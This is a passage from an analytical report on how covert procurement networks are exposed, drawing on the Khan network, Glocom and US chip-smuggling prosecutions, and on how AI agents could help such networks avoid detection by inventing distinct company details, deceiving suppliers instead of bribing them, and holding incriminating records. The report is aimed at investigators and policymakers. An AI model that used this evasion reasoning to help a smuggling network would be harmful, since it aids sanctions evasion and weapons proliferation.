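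The network quickly replaced things that were easy to replace, such as its website. The site went down soon after the investigators wrote to the Malaysian companies. According to Arab News' *N.Korea spy agency runs arms operation out of Malaysia, UN says*, Glocom had registered a new site in mid-December 2016, this time with no Malaysian contacts. In a later report, the United Nations investigators said Glocom's global operations were continuing despite the exposure.

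### Why networks reuse details

Reusing addresses, people and accounts saves the money and effort of arranging new ones. Kim Chol-sam, who represented a North Korean bank in the Chinese port of Dalian, paid a firm to help set up several companies in Hong Kong. Each company then needed an owner, an address and usually a bank account.

Keeping every company's details separate is also a lot of work, as Arnold points out in a RUSI commentary, and Glocom's network relied on a small staff. Kim Chang-hyok, the Pan Systems representative in Malaysia, was a founding director of International Golden Services and a director of four other companies there, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

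Trusted people are even harder to find. A. Q. Khan built his nuclear supply network from former schoolmates and colleagues. Russell and Boureston write that he encouraged his associates to bring in friends and relatives. UN investigators quoted by C4ADS observed that North Korean networks can change shell companies quickly but often keep the same people for years.

Business partners may also be scarce. Fortune's *North Korea’s Complex Sanctions-Evading Network Could Be Defeated* (2017) reports that a second C4ADS study traced most trade with North Korea to a small number of interconnected Chinese firms. Few banks will knowingly serve such firms, and a new bank may ask questions that the old one has stopped asking.

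Reuse is therefore often a reasonable choice rather than a mistake. A network that gives every company its own director is harder to trace through the registry, but its organisers have to trust many more people, any of whom might talk.

### What AI makes cheap

An AI agent can invent a company name, build a website and write emails in a distinct style for almost nothing. Registering the company may also become easier. Arnold notes that some firms offer company registration through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, so an agent could register companies without anyone filling in a form.

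Other details remain scarce because somebody outside the network has to provide or accept them. A bank has to agree to open an account, and a landlord has to rent out a workshop. An import history takes time to build and requires goods to cross a border. Arnold suggests AI could arrange small, apparently legitimate transactions to make a company look authentic. That could produce some payment records, but the network would still need money, an account and someone to trade with.

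Directors are scarce only where someone verifies their identities. Arnold expects networks to use synthetic identities, which mix real and invented personal information, as directors and shareholders. This could work where a registry does not check the details it receives, but is less likely to work where officials check a passport with the country that issued it or ask the director to appear in person. Kim Chol-sam's registration of one of his Hong Kong companies shows why checks matter. He posed as a South Korean and invented a home address in Seoul, but gave the number of his North Korean passport.

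If AI removes the overlaps in details that are easy to create, investigators will have to rely more on those that are hard to obtain. This change began before generative AI was widely available. In 2017 the United Nations investigators described a trend towards front companies in Hong Kong and mainland China whose registration papers showed no link to North Korea, often because foreigners had registered them. The investigators found this through financial records, which most private researchers cannot see.

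### How often chance repeats a detail

Some overlaps happen by chance. Suppose *n* companies each choose a detail, such as a mailing address, at random from *m* equally likely possibilities. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of companies, and each pair has a 1 in *m* chance of matching. The chance that at least two companies share the detail is about

1 − exp(−*n*(*n* − 1)/2*m*)

where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Forty companies make 780 pairs. If they choose from 1,000 possibilities, the chance of a match is about 54%. If they choose from 100,000, it is under 1%. This is the advantage that AI offers a network, since it can invent 100,000 plausible details about as easily as 1,000.

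The advantage shrinks quickly as the network grows. A network of 400 companies has 79,800 pairs, so even with 100,000 possible details, the chance that at least one pair matches is back to about 55%. To keep the risk constant, a network that grows tenfold needs about a hundred times as many possible details.

The formula assumes that nobody checks for repeats, which may be realistic if several people or agents set up companies separately. But software that keeps one list can avoid repeats, and it needs only as many details as there are companies. So for details that are easy to obtain, the formula probably overstates what investigators would find in a well-coordinated AI-run network.

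However carefully the software keeps its records, some companies must share directors and premises when there are too few for each company to have its own. Suppose the 40 companies have only eight directors and five premises, and each company has a different combination of the two. Investigators who start with one company will find four more with the same director. Those five companies use all five premises, which lead to the other 35. In practice, the details would rarely be arranged so conveniently, and investigators might find only part of the network.

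### Would AI-made companies look alike?

Companies with no address or director in common might still resemble each other if one AI system created them. The system might repeat phrases on their websites, register them in bursts or give them similar ownership chains.

Repeated names and wording are the easiest to imagine, because an AI system may not choose evenly. If it picked names for 40 companies evenly from 100,000 possibilities, the chance that two would match is under 1%. That rises to about 85% if it picked one of 100 favourites half the time. A check for duplicates would catch identical names, but might not catch a habit, such as always describing a company's history in the same order.

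Timing could give investigators a clue if networks behave as Arnold predicts. He describes shell companies that lie dormant until AI software detects a trigger, such as a new round of sanctions. If 30 inactive companies began trading in the week after an announcement, investigators would have a reason to compare them. But honest importers also look for new suppliers when sanctions change.

The structure of the companies might be another clue. Arnold suggests that AI could design ownership chains mathematically optimised to hide the owner. If the same software designed many of these chains, they might use similar countries and the same number of layers. But accountants also sell standard structures to honest clients, and an AI system could vary its designs on purpose.

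The evidence for any of these marks is thin. Arnold forecasts that AI will make companies look more distinct. The nearest experimental evidence is the loan-document study by Ren and colleagues, in which one editing process accidentally left mismatched account numbers in many of the forged files. This shows that automated work can repeat a flaw, but not that investigators could recognise AI-made companies as related, especially if the AI system checked its work.

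Wording typical of a popular AI model is also like a secretarial firm's address, because too many innocent companies share it. It might help investigators decide which companies in a suspicious cluster to examine first, but searching a whole registry for it would produce very many false matches. To test how useful such wording is, researchers could mix several sets of AI-made company records with records from ordinary firms, some of which also used AI, and count how often software grouped the wrong companies together.

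## Bribes, profits and the trails they leave

The directors, bank accounts and premises that AI cannot invent have to come from people, who usually want money. A payment may persuade a reluctant seller or official, but it can also leave a trail for investigators.

### Whom a network has to pay

In *Corruption and Nuclear Proliferation* (2009), the Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn argues that a weapons programme needs foreign suppliers for what it cannot make itself. They may help because they share its cause, do not know what they are really supplying, or are paid. Bunn argues that most nuclear proliferation probably depends on such payments, and that they were critical to the programmes of Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran. His evidence comes from known cases, so the selection problem applies here too.

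His definition of corruption covers anyone who misuses entrusted power for private gain, including employees of private firms. An engineer who sells his employer's centrifuge drawings is therefore corrupt, but a firm that sold Iraq centrifuge-related equipment believing it was for the oil industry is not.

A network may need money to persuade someone to supply the goods, and then to get the sale past the supplier's internal review, the export licensing system and customs. Bunn describes a Russian customs official who questioned the low declared value of some boxes of missile guidance equipment bound for Iraq, but reportedly approved them in return for a bribe.

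Suppliers could earn a great deal. Gotthard Lerch, who began supplying A. Q. Khan while working for a German company, reportedly arranged the Khan network's first deal with Iran in the 1980s. Iran paid $10 million for centrifuge designs and components, and Lerch kept $3 million of it. The German engineer Bruno Stemmler gave Iraq centrifuge drawings, stolen components and a lot of personal help for just over $1 million.

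Pakistan's anti-corruption bureau compiled a dossier of 700 to 800 pages on Khan, which reportedly confirmed that he had skimmed 10% from his own laboratory's procurement contracts. He owned at least nine houses and controlled bank accounts containing about $8 million.

Some of these figures are better supported than others. Bunn states Stemmler's payment as fact but presents Lerch's share and the contents of the dossier as reported, though he spoke to the investigator who reviewed the dossier. No court tested the dossier, because the bureau decided Khan was too powerful to prosecute.

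### How greed can expose a network

Khan was well known for his wealth despite his modest government salary, but this does not seem to have brought him down. Bunn's account of the network's end mentions that foreign intelligence services recruited Urs Tinner, a participant, that a ship carrying centrifuge parts was seized, and that Libya decided to reveal its dealings. Unexplained wealth is useful as a clue only if somebody is able and willing to ask about it, and Khan reportedly spent some of his money on the officers in charge of security at his laboratory.

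Greed can also distort what a network buys. According to the dossier, Khan had the laboratory order far more of some expensive items than it needed and apparently sold the surplus. Bunn found no evidence that Khan's corruption slowed Pakistan's weapons programme, but says it certainly made the programme more expensive. An alert supplier might notice an oversized order or an unusually generous price, but this is an inference, and Bunn gives no case where either led to detection.

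There is better evidence that quarrels over money can expose people. A Russian criminal case in 2003 revealed that a businessman, Boris Markin, had offered $750,000 for weapons-grade plutonium on behalf of a foreign client. He paid $50,000 in advance to two residents of Sarov, a closed city that houses a nuclear weapons laboratory, but they had no access to plutonium and kept the money. Markin then went to the Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic security agency, and accused them of fraud, although his own attempt to buy plutonium was a serious crime. Bunn suggests that Markin may have feared his client more than the authorities.

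A participant who joined for money may also change sides for money, or for a lighter sentence. But this does not apply to everyone who takes a payment. Stemmler was already well off when he sold Iraq the drawings, and angry with the employer that had forced him out as head of its laboratory. Resentment may have mattered to him as much as the million dollars.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 US authorities announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia AI chips to China. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. Hsu and others had exported, or tried to export, chips worth at least $160 million. He and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

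The money reached Hsu indirectly, through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. One payment was much easier to trace. The Wire China, a news magazine, citing court documents, reports that a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as the deposit on a $55.6 million order.

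Hsu told Lenovo that the chips were for an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo says he falsified his paperwork and compliance assurances, and the court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme. So the network paid Hsu and deceived Lenovo, and this single purchase involved two of Bunn's categories.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who heads a Virginia IT company with a Chinese parent. Gong allegedly hired workers to cover the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand. Both men have pleaded not guilty. The details below about them and the people they allegedly worked with come from the complaints.

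In May 2025 agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, removed more than $30 million worth of chips and other equipment from a warehouse in New Jersey. According to the affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the people waiting for the goods believed that an undercover agent had stolen them, and one of them offered him $1 million for their return. He asked the agent to make up an invoice so that the US company sending the money could justify the payment in its books.

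He also insisted on an inspection first. The agent asked who would be coming and received six names, at least four of them employees of Yuan's company. The inspectors checked the boxes, and the $1 million arrived in a bank account the government had set up. When three lorries came to collect the goods the next day, agents openly detained the shipment. The offer had given investigators a request for a false invoice, a bank transfer and a list of people to interview.

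The group then allegedly discussed what to tell the government officials, who were asking for an invoice and proof of payment. According to a planning document, if the group named a certain Singapore company as the seller, investigators might retrieve its records from SWIFT, the system that banks use to send payment messages. Yuan allegedly said that if his company now posed as the customer, the timing on some of the documents would be wrong. The group could not get a bank to record an April payment to match a contract written in June.

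It is not clear what first alerted the investigators. Both complaints say that on 10 May 2025 agents already investigating the scheme "received information" about the chips in New Jersey. An analyst quoted by The Wire China says that someone reported it out of goodness of heart, but the magazine says it is unclear who tipped off the agents. Three months earlier, agents had seized one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta, the earliest government action in the public account. CyberScoop reports that the shipping information was incorrect, but why agents looked at that shipment is not public.

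Money may have played a small part. According to a footnote in Fox's affidavit, the logistics company handling the chips began leasing the New Jersey warehouse because of a pricing dispute. Neither complaint connects the dispute with the tip, so the dispute doesn't establish that an angry business partner called the authorities. The bank transfers helped to show what Hsu had done, but nothing in the public record suggests that they started the investigation.

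The charges against Gong and Yuan were still allegations in June 2026, when the judge in Houston delayed their trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Hsu's sentencing had been set for 18 February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison.

### What changes when software does the work

AI agents do not buy houses and have no use for private commissions. If they took over a network's correspondence and bookkeeping, the people who used to do that work could no longer use it to skim money or fall out over their shares.

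But the large sums in Bunn's cases went to people with access or authority, not to clerks. Stemmler sold drawings and components he had stolen from his employer. Lerch had contacts and access to centrifuge technology. Khan could skim because he controlled the budget, and a person in charge of AI agents could do the same. Software might have replaced some of Lerch's work as a go-between, but it could not have supplied what Stemmler stole. In Hsu's case, an AI agent could have written the emails to Lenovo, but the network would still have needed an American company with a bank account.

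A bigger change could come from deceiving people whom a network would once have paid. Bunn cites an economic model by Huther and Shah, in which people are corrupt when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. In its simplest form, a person accepts a bribe *b* if

*b* > *pL*

where *p* is the chance of being caught and *L* is what the person would then lose. Suppose an export manager thinks there is a 10% chance of being caught, and that this would cost him $3 million in fines and lost earnings. He will want more than $300,000 to help. If the machine costs $1 million, the network has to spend over $1.3 million, and the manager has to explain or hide his share. If AI agents can convince him that the buyer is a car-parts firm, the network pays the normal price and he has nothing to hide. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out conscience and resentment, but it shows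 why better deception would be attractive.

Deception would work better for some goods than for others. A false buyer of servers can be plausible because many honest firms buy them. Far fewer firms have a reason to ask for centrifuge drawings. Bunn writes that most of the suppliers who sold controlled technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for large sums knew what it was for. Suppliers of such technology can still sometimes be deceived. Managers at a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for Libya said they had believed the parts were for the oil industry.

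Bunn describes a grey area between bribery and deception, in which sellers persuade themselves that nothing is wrong despite obvious signs. A salesperson who will earn a commission on a large order has a reason to accept a weak explanation, and AI agents could provide a more convincing one. The commission would be legal and appear in the company's accounts, so investigators would find no bribe.

Investigators would still find the purchase money, because deceiving the seller does not make the goods cheaper and the hidden buyer's funds have to reach the front company. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announces the charges, which no court has tested. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's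 smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that Lui gave chip manufacturers false papers naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. They also say his company received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipment companies in Malaysia.

If that is right, nobody had to bribe the manufacturers, but the scheme still left a very large trail at the banks. The trail was also unusual, because shipping firms normally charge customers for moving servers and do not pay for the servers themselves. A bank could notice this even if nobody in the network lived beyond their means. But an AI-run network might choose a more convincing payer, and a bank has much less reason to be suspicious when one trading company pays another.

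### Who would still know

A network that deceives more people needs fewer participants who know its purpose. Bunn writes that the Khan network included individuals or firms in some twenty countries, and that most of them knew they were contributing to nuclear proliferation. If AI agents could deceive even half of such suppliers, far fewer people could describe the scheme to an investigator or demand more money for their silence.

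Deceived people pose a different risk to the network than bribed ones. The Russian customs official who took a bribe had a reason to keep quiet, because he had committed a crime. An official who merely believed a false declaration can report it as soon as he has doubts, though he may never have any, and he knows much less than a bribed supplier would. A network that switches from paying people to deceiving them therefore has fewer people who could expose it fully, but more who could report a suspicion without incriminating themselves.

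Some people will also work out the truth from the goods they handle. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) describes a worker whom Gong allegedly paid in cash or by cheque to change labels. The worker told investigators that Gong had never explained the purpose, but he suspected "it was not a good thing". He could see that the boxes contained Nvidia products, and he had learned from news and online videos that they could not go to China. Even if an AI agent had sent him his instructions and a harmless explanation, he would still have seen the Nvidia products.

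The value of the goods is a further problem for a network that wants to involve few people. Erich Grunewald, who has studied chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that, as he understands it, quite a lot of people smuggle opportunistically. They may own a legitimate trading company and realise they can make a large profit by reselling chips. Such people could offer their services to an AI-run network as readily as to any other, and they would bring useful assets, such as a real trading history.

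The $2.5 billion server case, in which Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty, involves people much closer to the seller. Prosecutors describe Sun in the indictment as a broker and "fixer", The Indian Express reports. They also charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). If the allegations against Liaw are true, a network of that size still relied on insiders, even though ordinary sellers can sometimes be deceived. These schemes began before AI agents could do much of the work, so we cannot infer from them whether a later network would need the same people.

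People outside the network may also want a share. In New Jersey, the buyers found it believable that a man at a warehouse had stolen their chips and would return them for $1 million, about 3% of what they were worth. A real thief could have made the same demand of a network run entirely by AI agents. The agents could not easily report the theft to the police, so they would have to either pay him and leave a bank record or refuse and lose the goods.

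## Informants, whistleblowers and cooperating defendants

People inside a network can also choose to expose it. An intelligence service may recruit a member as an informant, or a whistleblower may report what they have seen. A cooperating defendant helps prosecutors after an arrest, usually in return for a lighter sentence. All of them need to know something worth reporting, and a network that gave its planning and correspondence to AI agents would have fewer people who do.

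### The Tinner family

The best-known case is A. Q. Khan's nuclear supply network. Three Swiss members of the network, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, also became CIA agents. By most accounts, the CIA recruited Urs first, in about 2000. He later worked at the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for Libya, so he was well placed to report on its output. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the CIA had paid the family as much as $10 million, and that the Tinners had helped it get sabotaged equipment into Iran and Libya.

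Much about the recruitment is still uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security published a paper on it in December 2010, seven years after the network was exposed, and called the paper "a preliminary assessment". By then the Swiss government had destroyed many of the files in the case. Leonard Weiss, in a review of David Albright's book *Peddling Peril*, says the Tinners provided important information that helped unravel at least part of the network, which leaves open how much of the network they knew about.

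Helping the CIA did not protect the Tinner family from prosecution in Switzerland. Swiss prosecutors accused them of breaking nonproliferation laws and, because they had worked for a foreign intelligence service, anti-espionage laws. The US government protested. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted all three under a simplified procedure in which they admitted the main charges, but none had to return to prison. Procurement networks usually cross several borders, so an informant may risk prosecution by governments that never agreed to any deal.

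### What else exposed the Khan network

The Tinners were only one source. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that US and other intelligence agencies had watched Khan closely since the late 1970s. In 1995 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) obtained Iraqi memos about Khan's offer to help Iraq with centrifuges and a bomb design. UN inspectors had found the memos after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected. They were on a farm he owned. In February 2003 inspectors in Iran saw centrifuges with a recognisably Dutch design, which pointed to the designs Khan had taken from Europe in the 1970s.

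None of this was enough to stop him. When US officials confronted Pakistan, it typically denied the accusations, and the officials were unwilling or unable to show it enough evidence to change its position. In October 2003 US, British, German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German-registered ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya then gave up its nuclear weapons programme and told inspectors about its purchases, which included an order for 10,000 centrifuges and drawings of nearly every part of a nuclear weapon.

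The US government could now put much more pressure on Pakistan. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, recalled telling Pakistan's president that the United States knew so much it would go public within weeks. Khan was in custody soon afterwards. That threat would have been harder to make with an informant's reports alone, because publishing them might have exposed the informant. Officials could show people the ship's cargo without that risk.

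Albright and Hinderstein point out that the authorities took the Malaysian-made parts off the ship but missed many others from Turkey. Urs Tinner had worked at the Malaysian factory, so if the tip came from him, it might have covered only the part of the business he knew. But Albright and Hinderstein do not link the missed parts to him, and the intelligence may have been incomplete for other reasons.

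Accounts also differ on what Libya did before the seizure. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, described the Libyan case as an American intelligence success. Weiss summarises a different account that the journalist Seymour Hersh gave in The New Yorker in 2004. In Hersh's version, the seizure was a staged sting. The Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi wanted better relations with the West and approved giving the Americans and British details of the centrifuge deal. Both accounts are hard to check because Hersh relied on unnamed intelligence sources, and Albright's book, which largely accepts Tenet's version, contains 95 references to unidentified sources by Weiss's count. Weiss dates the seizure to October 2002, but October 2003 fits better with Libya's decision to end its programme in December 2003.

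If Hersh is right, the most important informant was the customer. AI agents could do little to prevent that, because however well they run a network, its hidden customer still knows what it ordered and can change sides.

The Khan case also shows that having an informant inside a network does not guarantee that a government will stop it. Weiss writes that the CIA had infiltrated Khan's operation while Pakistan was still building its own bomb in the 1970s and 1980s, but that no arrests followed. He suggests that one reason may have been to protect agents inside the network. Hersh quoted an American intelligence officer who said the government had had every opportunity to stop Khan 15 years earlier. Albright and Hinderstein give other reasons, including a conflict between US and Pakistani priorities and an incomplete picture of what Khan was doing. Protecting an informant can therefore give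 a government a reason to wait while the network keeps trading.

### How an arrest turns a participant

An arrest changes what a participant has to lose. In a typical American case, prosecutors show the defendant's lawyer some of their evidence, and the defendant then decides whether to go to trial, plead guilty, or plead guilty and cooperate. Cooperation usually begins with an interview in which the defendant describes what they know. If prosecutors find the information useful, they may later ask the judge for a sentence below the usual range, though the judge can refuse.

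Suppose a front company's director faces ten years in prison and thinks there is an 80% chance of conviction. His expected sentence at trial is eight years, so a deal that would probably mean three years would reduce it by five. He may still refuse out of loyalty to the others or fear of them, but the deal gives him a strong reason to talk. These numbers are invented, and real defendants may care more about the worst outcome than the average.

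The deal also depends on what the defendant can offer, and prosecutors have little reason to reward someone who knows only about his own crime. They also have to be careful with a cooperating defendant's statements, because he could get a shorter sentence by exaggerating someone else's role. A statement is much stronger if it matches an independent record, such as a bank transfer or a booking with a freight forwarder. A guilty plea alone does not show that the defendant cooperated, and courts often seal cooperation agreements, so the public record probably understates how many cases depend on cooperation.

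One arrest can expose other people because of how criminals hold each other to their promises. Members of a criminal organisation cannot go to court if a partner cheats them. *How to Organize Crime* (2008), by the economists Mariagiovanna Baccara and Heski Bar-Isaac, models an alternative in which members can give each other damaging information about themselves. The holder can use this information to punish a partner who cheats, which makes it safer to cooperate. But if the police catch the holder, they can also reach everyone the information concerns.

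A network therefore has to choose between trust and safety. Depending on how likely the police are to detect each member, the best arrangement in the model may be separate pairs, or a hub in which one member holds information about everyone else. It may also be best for members to share no information and accept less cooperation.

A hypothetical example, not taken from the paper, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a network has ten members, each with an independent 5% chance of arrest in a given year. If no member can incriminate another, each has a 5% risk of exposure. That risk rises to about 10% if the members form five pairs and the two people in each pair can incriminate each other, and to about 40% if all ten can incriminate each other. If one hub can incriminate the other nine, but they cannot incriminate anyone, each of the nine has a risk of about 10%, as in pairs. However, there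 is a 5% chance that the police catch the hub and expose all ten in the same year, compared with about 1 in 110,000 that all ten are exposed with pairs.

AI agents could change this trade-off. They don't need damaging information about each other to follow instructions, so replacing members of a network with agents removes some of the links that one arrest would expose. An AI agent could even act as the hub. It could store incriminating messages sent by every hired driver and nominee, none of whom would know about the others, and the police cannot arrest it or offer it a shorter sentence. But investigators might seize the agent's files, which would incriminate everyone in them. The hired people would also have nothing to hold over their employer, so they might well demand payment in advance or refuse the job.

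### Who becomes a whistleblower

Most research on whistleblowers concerns ordinary companies and government agencies. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading news articles, interviews and other sources, then recorded details such as the whistleblower's job and apparent motives.

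At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 90% knew the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third seemed to have a grudge. Financial motives appeared in only 27% of cases, but only four whistleblowers used a legal process that might have paid them, so the low figure does not show that money has little effect. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report.

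Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation for reporting it, and four people received death threats. At least two thirds first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Half initially told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it.

The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded and became well known, so it cannot show what share of insiders speak up, or whether those who do know more than those who keep quiet. Beri and Baker partly addressed this by looking at colleagues who had not reported, but found too little information to publish as data. They had to judge motives from public accounts, and whistleblowers have good reason to emphasise moral motives. The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing several sources for each case.

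The organisations were also very different from a procurement network. The median one had about 38,000 employees, most of whom were presumably doing honest work. An employee who discovers a fraud there can complain to a manager or a lawyer, but a front company with three employees has no compliance department, and its director may have created it for the fraud. The findings are probably more relevant to sellers, banks and forwarders than to the core of the network. The anonymous tip about Tommy Shad English's company must have come from someone with access to his emails, but nobody has said publicly who that was.

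### Rewards for reporting smugglers

The United States already pays whistleblowers in some areas. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker report that the SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, and that 62% of award recipients were insiders.

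The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme for export controls. Under the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would pay people whose information led to a fine of more than $1 million between 10% and 30% of the amount it collected. Informants would not have to be US citizens and could report anonymously, though the department could ask for their names before paying them.

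The text does not expressly exclude people who took part in the smuggling, but it bars awards for information obtained by breaking federal or state criminal law, which might exclude some of them. It also excludes anyone on certain sanctions and export blacklists. Compliance staff and auditors could claim an award only in certain circumstances, for example if they reported the problem internally and then waited at least 120 days.

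Employers could not punish people for reporting, and someone who lost their job could sue in a US court. But that may not help a warehouse worker in Malaysia much if their employer has no business in the United States. The provisions on awards and protection also don't grant immunity from prosecution, so a participant who wanted a lighter sentence would still have to negotiate with prosecutors.

The bill is not yet law. congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows that an amended text by Senator Mike Rounds reached the Senate floor on 20 May 2026, and Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* records that the Senate passed the bill without objection. A House committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but there is no public record of a vote by the full House. In June, Representative Kean of New Jersey proposed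 adding the measure to the annual defence bill. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists a Kean amendment on counter-drone technology, but apparently not this one.

A serious objection is that fines on foreign resellers are hard to collect. The award depends on how much money the government collects, and a reseller in another country may have few assets in the United States or may close. If the Commerce Department fined a reseller $10 million but collected only $50,000, the whistleblower would get between $5,000 and $15,000, quite possibly less than losing their job cost them. If the department collected the full $10 million from an American server maker, the award would be between $1 million and $3 million. The programme would therefore give people the strongest reason to report companies that American investigators can already reach.

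Seizing the goods might not solve this problem. The House text lists forfeiture of property among the results the programme should reward, but the clause that sets the award counts only fines. If investigators seized $30 million worth of chips and never collected a fine, the informant who led them to the chips might receive nothing.

The objection is weaker where a foreign reseller's employee can also identify a guilty American supplier, because the fines could then be large. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Rounds's office said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. People may also report for moral reasons or out of anger at an employer, even if they expect little money.

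A reward programme also needs staff to read the tips. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people. Awards often come years after the tip, so the two figures do not refer to the same tips, but most tips clearly do not lead to an award. Beri and Baker cite critics who say that 30 to 50 employees are far too few to handle the tips. AI could increase the number of false or useless tips, but it could also help officials sort them.

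### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

A simple calculation shows how the size of a network might affect the risk that somebody talks. Suppose *n* people know about the network, and each has a probability *q* of exposing it in any one year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes it within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nt*)

The table uses a three-year period, the median duration of continuing wrongdoing in the cases that Beri and Baker could date. The yearly probabilities are illustrative.

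| People who know | Yearly chance per person | Chance of exposure in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | about 95% |
| 10 | 2% | about 45% |
| 5 | 2% | about 26% |
| 5 | 5% | about 54% |
| 5 | 0.5% | about 7% |

If a network shrinks from 50 people to five and nothing else changes, its risk drops from about 95% to about 26%. But the yearly risk per person may well change too. It could rise to 5% because investigators can concentrate on fewer people, or because each person knows more and can get a better deal. It could also fall to 0.5% because an organiser can choose five people more carefully than 50 and pay them better.

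Nobody has measured *q* for procurement networks. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate a similar number, the rate at which people leak, to find out whether very large conspiracies could stay secret. He used three real scandals: the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated; and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The estimate most favourable to the conspirators was about four leaks per million people per year. Grimes calculated that even at that rate, a faked moon landing involving some 411,000 people would probably come to light within four years.

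At Grimes's rate, a network of 50 people would have about a 0.06% chance of exposure in three years. At 2% per person per year, the chance is 95%. The formulas are similar and the number of people is the same, so almost all the difference comes from the assumed leak rate.

Critics object that Grimes counted whole workforces as conspirators. Most people who worked for the surveillance agency probably did not know what Snowden knew, and counting them makes the leak rate per informed person look too low. But all three of Grimes's cases came to light, and leaving out secrets that nobody leaked makes the rate look too high. It is hard to know which error is larger. One version of the model also has a mathematical flaw. When the number of conspirators shrinks over time, the calculated chance that the secret has already come out can fall, which is impossible.

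Grimes's rate would be a poor guide to procurement networks even if it were accurate. Most of the people he counted worked for large institutions and had no particular reason to fear arrest. A chip smuggler may face years in prison and can offer prosecutors cooperation in return for leniency. But a smuggler who talks admits to a crime, and may fear the rest of the network more than an office worker would fear colleagues.

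Both calculations assume that people decide independently. In practice, members of a network share a boss and the same fears, and they often hear about the same arrests. Suppose half of all networks are so tightly controlled that nobody ever talks, while in the other half each member has a 4% chance of talking each year. The average is still 2%, but a network of 50 has about a 50% chance of exposure over three years, instead of 95%. For a network of five, the chance is about 23%, close to the original 26%. If loyalty or fear affects everyone in a network together, cutting the number of members makes less difference than it does in the simple formula.

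The first arrest may also persuade several other people to seek deals before their information loses its value. This might not change the chance of a first leak very much, but it could cause the loss of the whole network rather than one front company.

The formula also treats everyone as equally knowledgeable. If a network has 50 people but only ten know enough to expose it, the relevant figure in the table is 45%. Sources can disagree about how many people to count, even in Khan's well-studied network. Bunn says that most of its participants knew its purpose, while Albright and Hinderstein say that many of its suppliers did not know the real purpose of what they made. Both may be true if Khan had many suppliers and most of them knew, but they give very different impressions of how many people could have informed on him.

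### A network with fewer people to turn

An AI-run network might need only a few people who knew its purpose, for example one to provide the money and another to direct the AI agents. With fewer insiders, the chance that one of them would contact the authorities would be lower, unless they were much more likely to talk than members of an ordinary network. An intelligence service would also have fewer people to recruit. The CIA could approach Urs Tinner because the Khan network needed his technical skills. If AI agents had handled the orders and drawings, the network might have needed fewer people like him, though it would still have needed a factory to make the parts.

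A network that uses AI agents would have fewer possible informants, but each could do far more damage. A supplier in the Khan network might have known about one factory or one type of component. Someone who directs AI agents may have access to the accounts and correspondence of every front company, and could give investigators all of it at once. A careful organiser might try to prevent this by giving each person access to only a few companies, but would then need more people or have to leave more of the work unsupervised.

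If no person directed the network, investigators would have no such insider to persuade to cooperate. They would have to rely on people who had dealt with the AI agents, and perhaps on the agents themselves, if the agents reported what they were doing. A driver might remember an address, and a nominee might still have the messages offering to pay for the use of her name. Neither could say what the network was for, or who would receive the goods, unless the agents had told them.

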